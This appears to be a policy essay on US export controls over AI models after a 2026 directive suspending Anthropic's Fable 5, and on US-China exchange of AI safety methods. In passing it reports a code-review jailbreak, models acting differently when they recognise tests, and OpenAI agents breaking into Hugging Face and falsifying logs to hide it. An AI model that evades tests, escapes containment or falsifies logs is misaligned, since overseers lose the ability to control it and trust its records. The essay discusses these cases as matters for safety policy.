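Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that Anthropic partly lifted in Mythos 5 for a smaller group of users. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

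The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed showed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. According to S&P Global, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told members of Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". The government didn't publish that evaluation, so outsiders can't tell who was right about the danger.

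On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 remained unavailable (Fortune, 2026). In a letter on 30 June, he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Users regained access the next day, but the department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

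Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the first letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. BIS can do this through a private "is informed" letter to a single company. Just Security notes that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

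Both grounds are open to question. Section 744.22 concerns particular users in particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries. The Export Control Reform Act also sets out a process for identifying emerging technologies, which includes consultation between agencies and public notice. Four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had followed that process, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

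The larger question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer and never sees the weights or the code. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't have it.

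The government could reply that users can extract some of a model's abilities by distilling its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to partly reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the compiled form. A skilled programmer can do this, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude object code. The comparison works well for foreigners inside the United States but less well for those abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. Even so, Anthropic's users don't receive the model in any form.

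Another theory is that a model's answer counts as technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. This could justify blocking some answers to some people, but the letter controlled the whole model and named no such items.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the requirement a week later, leaving the legal argument unresolved.

The letter could have hindered safety work as well as misuse. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch. While the letter was in force, the institute's British staff would have needed a licence to continue, and so would any foreign safety researcher at Anthropic.

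### Six transfers under the American rules

The table applies only if the material contains no controlled weapons or hacking information, no military-intelligence organisation is involved and the Treasury has not sanctioned the receiver.

| Transfer | Chinese company not on the Entity List | Company on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| A paper posted online | Free | Free |
| Evaluation code posted online | Free | Free |
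| Open weights | Free | Free |
| A private workshop on unpublished methods | Probably free | Needs a licence |
| A closed safety classifier, sent as a file | Probably free | Needs a licence |
| A closed safety classifier, used over the internet | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Evaluation code is easy to share when it is general software such as Inspect. A particular test may be harder to share, because the Commerce Control List covers some information about making pathogens and some software for breaking into computers. A developer could publish the framework and keep such a test private, but would then probably need a licence to share the test even with an unlisted Chinese company.

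Export controls don't apply to open weights once anyone can download them. Until then the weights are unpublished, and the government could send the developer a letter like the one Anthropic received. A court would then have to decide whether stopping the release was a prior restraint, with only *Bernstein* and a few similar cases to guide it.

The workshop's organisers need to know who is coming, because an unlisted university may send a researcher who also works for a listed institute. The safest plan is to publish the slides first and discuss nothing else, but that removes most of the reason to hold a private workshop.

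The classifier is the hardest case. If its American owner runs it on its own computers and a Chinese company sends requests to be checked, BIS's older advice implies that nothing has been exported. Under the June letter's reasoning, the same service would be an export that BIS could stop at any time, so a Chinese company would be unwise to rely on it for safety.

### China's rules

China's Export Control Law took effect on 1 December 2020. It covers military, nuclear and dual-use items, including related technical data. Like the American rules, it can apply even when nothing crosses a border, because it also covers transfers of controlled items from Chinese citizens or organisations to foreign ones.

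A separate catalogue lists technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. To export a restricted technology, a company needs preliminary approval before it begins serious negotiations. In August 2020, while the United States was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added technology for recommending content to individual users to the catalogue. It also added "AI interactive interface technology", which includes speech recognition and "interactive understanding".

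None of this was aimed at alignment techniques, but "interactive understanding" is vague enough that an official could apply it to training a chatbot. A Chinese company that wanted to teach an American one how it trains its models to refuse requests would have reason to ask for permission first. Publication seems much safer, because the catalogue's licensing rules concern transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation, and Chinese developers regularly publish papers and open weights, including Qwen3Guard's. In practice, both countries mostly allow publication but require official permission for private exchange.

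### When doubt stops lawful exchange

People who are unsure of the law often stop doing things it allows. In May 2019, after the Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List, IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It lifted the ban a few days later, after the department clarified the rules. American engineers also held back in international technical standards bodies because they didn't know whether they could discuss unpublished ideas with Huawei's engineers in the room.

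Security research offers a closer parallel to AI safety. In 2013 a group of countries that coordinate their export controls agreed to restrict some software and technology for breaking into computers. Researchers complained that the restrictions could cover the reports they send one another to get security flaws fixed. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard cited legal complications when it withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo where researchers demonstrate such flaws.

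Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 also went further than the order required, cutting off Americans under a rule about foreigners. These cases show that legal doubt can deter lawful exchange, but not how much exchange about AI safety it has prevented, because a researcher who decides not to answer a Chinese colleague's email leaves no record.

Some American politicians want tighter limits. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban American companies and individuals from doing AI research or trading AI technology with Chinese organisations. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. The ban would cover joint work on safety as well as capability, and the risk of prosecution might deter even scientists who thought their projects were exempt.

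The government could instead write an exemption for safety work, as it did in both earlier disputes. In 2020 the Commerce Department allowed American companies to share some less sensitive technology with Huawei while developing standards, and in 2022 it extended this permission to cover other companies on the Entity List. In 2017 the countries that had restricted hacking technology agreed to exempt disclosing security flaws and responding to attacks.

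An exemption for AI safety would be harder to write, because methods such as RLHF can also improve a model's general performance. If the exemption depended on a method's purpose, almost any training technique could qualify. A narrower exemption could name specific material, such as reports of AI accidents, descriptions of jailbreaks, and refusal data without the harmful answers. It would have to cover organisations on the Entity List to make much difference, since EAR99 material can already go to most others. Sanctions and the limits on support by US persons would still apply unless the government changed those too.

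In the meantime, a laboratory can ask BIS whether it needs a licence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) gives BIS alone the power to decide what the EAR cover and explains how to request a decision. An answer would protect the laboratory better than its own lawyers' guess. However, companies relied for years on BIS's three opinions about remote access before the June letter departed from them.

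## What do scientists and officials of rival states pass to each other?

Export control law allows Americans and Chinese to share a good deal of information. Scientists from the two countries write papers together and meet at unofficial conferences, and their governments have held occasional talks on AI since 2024. These contacts have produced agreement about many of the dangers of AI, but there is little public evidence that participants in the meetings have passed on a safety method that a developer could use.

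### Papers written together

American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety research, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common home of American researchers' foreign co-authors and has stayed ahead since.

Most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their figures stop at about the time ChatGPT came out. Joint work may have fallen since then because of political hostility, or risen because of the growth of AI safety research.

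Co-authors probably exchange more useful material than anyone else, because they tell each other things they never publish. Suppose a student in Beijing notices that her reward model gives higher scores to longer answers, whatever they contain. She will tell her co-author in California that week and describe the three fixes that failed, whereas the paper may mention only the fix that worked. But most of this exchange is probably between universities, and a company such as DeepSeek benefits only if its staff read the paper or it hires one of the researchers.

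### Four meetings and five red lines

The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries. They are Track II dialogues, meaning talks between experts who don't speak for their governments. Signatories of the dialogues' statements include Canadian deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

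| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI risks, with developers spending at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five "red lines" that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | International plans for AI emergencies, evidence of safety from developers, and independent research on verification |
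| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on AI that is safe by design |

The Beijing statement has the most technical content. Its signatories agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself. They also agreed that no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

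A developer can't use a red line until someone turns it into a test, which takes many decisions. Suppose a model copies itself to a second computer after a tester left the password in an open file. One laboratory might count this as self-replication, while another might count it only if the model found the password without help. Both could sincerely support the Beijing statement and still report opposite results for the same model.

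The line on cyberattacks has the same problem. The scientists in Beijing did not say how much harm counts as serious, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's agents crossed the line when they broke into Hugging Face.

### Two documents with Chinese and American authors

In April 2025 about 100 researchers met in Singapore and drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Consensus divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems already in use. It also argues that competitors can share some safety work without losing their advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do.

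But aircraft makers have a stronger reason to share than AI companies. After a crash, investigators publish what went wrong, and regulators in many countries can ground every aircraft of the same type. No investigator or regulator has comparable power over both OpenAI and DeepSeek.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which was first published in full in January 2025. About 100 experts contributed, and the American and Chinese governments were among the 30 that named someone to its advisory panel. The contributors reviewed published research and made no policy recommendations. Officials in Washington and Beijing who read the report start from the same evidence, which should make later talks easier. But because it reviews published work, it can't give Chinese developers a method they couldn't already have found.

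### Agreement on paper

Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for parties who recognise shared views and then pursue common goals separately, as in a ministerial statement from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which 27 countries and the European Union signed. They use "collaboration" for parties who work on something together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in a joint test. By these definitions, joint papers are collaboration, while the statements from Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai are coordination.

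Official documents suggest that the United States and China have plenty to coordinate on. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They read each document in its original language, marked every passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, and graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. The overlap was at least moderate for every major type of risk except privacy.

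They graded the overlap on transparency to users as strong. The American standards agency, NIST, treats transparency as a basis for holding developers accountable, and a Chinese safety standard requires developers to disclose some information about their models. American and Chinese officials could sensibly discuss what to disclose. But neither document provides a technique for finding out what a model is doing, so discussion alone wouldn't make any model more transparent.

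The comparison also has weaknesses. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and President Trump has since cancelled one of the most important American ones, President Biden's executive order on AI. They settled the grades through discussion between researchers and did not formally measure how often the researchers agreed. Their decision to leave out international declarations is a strength, because governments may be franker when they write for their own citizens and companies.

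### What experts can discuss without leaking secrets

Experts who want to exchange more than vocabulary have to choose the right level of detail. At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, Sheehan suggested technical exchanges could cover how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he also asked how to build sandboxes, or sealed test environments, that would contain such models.

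Suppose an American tester finds that a model refuses 96% of requests for fraudulent emails when they look like test questions, but only 71% when they look like ordinary office work. She could tell a Chinese colleague any of four things:

| What she shares | Use to the Chinese tester | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Models sometimes recognise tests | Very little, since China's own safety framework describes the danger | Nothing |
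| How to make a test look like office work | A lot, because he can write his own tests | Little about any American model |
| Her test questions | A lot at first, until developers train models to pass them | What American testers look for |
| The two scores | Little | A weakness that an attacker could use |

The second row describes the best trade. The American gives the Chinese tester a method but keeps her model's results to herself. The method might still improve capability a little if it helps a developer find where a model fails at ordinary work. The American may also need an export licence to share the method if it is unpublished.

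This kind of exchange can happen without government involvement, but Chinese participants may want government backing. Kyle Chan of Brookings argued at the same event that an official dialogue matters because it signals approval from the top of the Chinese system.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before Biden left office, but in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country could keep that promise without sharing technical information with the other.

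Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had helped bring AI into a more practical kind of strategic dialogue. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that the two governments had agreed to new talks on AI safety, but by July they had announced few details. Both governments had become more worried about cyberattacks because Anthropic had released its Mythos model in April.

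The governments also agreed to set up a Board of Trade, but it is not a place to discuss AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* says the board seems to be meant for "non-sensitive goods", which leaves out AI and advanced chips.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. He said he wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), which should make it harder for China to use safety as a bargaining tool to get chips.

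Xi was in Washington later that week, and he and Trump agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the dialogue as a place to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. The White House used almost the same description but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the name Trump prefers. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

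### What an incident channel could carry

If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a test and shut down an American hospital's computers, China's government could warn Washington only if the company reported the accident to Chinese officials. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that both countries would need rules requiring such reports. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports.

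Chan expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack on a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, though the two may look identical to the victim. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, warns that it is unclear how one government would convince the other that an accident wasn't an attack.

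A short warning that agents have escaped could prevent a crisis, but it contains no safety method, while an explanation of how they escaped might include one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs, the records of a computer's activity. An engineer in either country can learn from that to keep logs where agents can't change them. Such an explanation could also help an attacker, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information.

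Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing", in which each side chooses a few incidents to report and may begin with ones already public. This avoids a long negotiation over what each government must disclose. But engineers would learn very little at first, because they can already read public reports.

### What happened in November

The clearest public promise to exchange safety methods came on 10 November, when Bessent announced in a New York speech that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted them to exchange practices for keeping human judgement in command.

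"Best practices" could refer to any row of the table above. A Chinese official who hears that American developers test models for several weeks learns a practice, but not how to run the tests.

Bessent planned to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and the emergency channel with Vice Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific countries. The Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) judged that earlier talks between the two men had produced few tangible results. As of 16 November, the emergency channel was not working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two governments still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials.

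When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese government's account also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

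The most specific result came from Bessent, who said in a television interview the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. "Major" and "involved" are also vague. For instance, an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute is involved, even though he has hardly checked any of them.

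After the meeting, news agencies reported remarks by Bessent and Xi, none of which mentioned an exchange of testing methods. Bessent and He may have exchanged some privately, but a promise made nine days earlier is not evidence that they did. American officials expected Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### How much each side is willing to give

Trump doesn't want the United States to share its technological lead with China. In September he told reporters that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His position was less clear in November. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports him as saying that both he and Xi wanted regulations, but he also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

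Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute linked to the Chinese state, answers Trump's worry about the lead by arguing that neither side needs to share model parameters or core technologies. This is true of incident reports and most testing procedures but less true of elicitation techniques, so the two sides would still have to check what they share.

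Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that the current relationship allows. He believes cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the frontier to think it can catch up. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

Chan draws a more hopeful conclusion from the American lead because he thinks Trump's confidence in it gives the president more room to approve talks. If so, that room could shrink as the lead appears to narrow. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models scored about 3% below American ones on benchmarks, compared with 15% earlier in the year. Public benchmarks probably understate the gap, but Trump may respond to the 3% figure.

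Some on the Chinese side fear that safety talks are a way to contain China's AI industry, and American actions in the week of the Shenzhen meeting gave them reason to. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, not including China, had agreed to jointly protect their AI supply chains. Asked about the agreement, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson objected to closed and exclusive groupings. The next day the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. A Chinese developer who then hears an American official recommend longer testing might reasonably wonder whether the aim is to improve safety or to delay Chinese companies.

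Some American arguments for dialogue could deepen the suspicion. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that the talks show Americans where Chinese AI is going, and that without them the United States would struggle to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to speak only in general terms at the next meeting.

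James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doesn't think arms control is a suitable model for now. The two governments see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, so he suggests discussing standards, principles and guidelines. These are easier to agree on than limits and contain less that an engineer could use.

### Working in the same room

A joint laboratory would let American and Chinese researchers share much more than they do in meetings. They could work on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so neither country would have to reveal its best systems. They would write the tests together, argue about the results and learn from each other's mistakes. As with any shared infrastructure, the risks would include leaked secrets and sabotage.

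The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a precedent from nuclear arms control. American and Soviet scientists took their instruments to each other's test sites and measured the size of nuclear explosions there. Each side could see how the other's equipment worked. Bucknall and colleagues credit such projects with helping to advance arms control agreements. The experiment had a narrow purpose, and both governments wanted the results.

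ITER, an international fusion project for which rival powers have pooled money and expertise, is a less encouraging example because it is nine years behind schedule. A new AI model can be out of date within a year, so a laboratory that took even two years to set up would miss several generations. Joint testing would be quicker to arrange. For instance, the organisers of the Singapore-led language tests could invite a Chinese institution to the next round without building anything.

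### Has any developer changed its practice?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, China did not join the governments' statement, but the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, signed the companies' pledges. The signatories promised to assess severe risks, set limits on how much risk they would accept, and be open about how they did so. Two years later, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 without publishing any results on the model's safeguards.

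Z.ai may still have done more testing because of the promise it made in Seoul. In American tests, its GLM-5.2 model resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models, and the company released the model's successor in stages. But Z.ai had commercial reasons for both steps, since customers want agents that strangers can't hijack, and no public evidence connects either step to the promise.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments that resembled the Seoul pledges. This is better evidence that Chinese companies adopt language from international meetings. But half of the leading Chinese developers had published no safety results by July 2026, so companies seem to have adopted the language more widely than the practice of reporting results.

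The research at Shanghai AI Laboratory looks like a more direct success for the dialogues. The laboratory tests for self-replication, which is one of the Beijing red lines. But it also cites published Western work on severe risks, so publication may have influenced this research at least as much as the dialogues did.

There is no sign of influence in the other direction either. No American developer has publicly credited talks with China for a change in how it trains or tests its models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face more than two years after the scientists in Beijing drew their red line on cyberattacks.

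Better evidence would include a developer naming a dialogue as its reason for adopting a test, or laboratories in both countries starting to use the same new test soon after their staff had met. Researchers could also compare companies that send people to the dialogues with companies that don't, before and after each meeting. They would have to account for careful companies being more likely to attend.

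Any influence so far has more likely come through regulators than through engineers. China's latest safety framework includes dangers that scientists at the dialogues had discussed for years, such as models that hide their abilities, though the officials who wrote it could have read about them in published papers instead. If China's mandatory standard for agents also covers these dangers, companies will have to change what they do, whether or not their engineers have had any contact with Americans.
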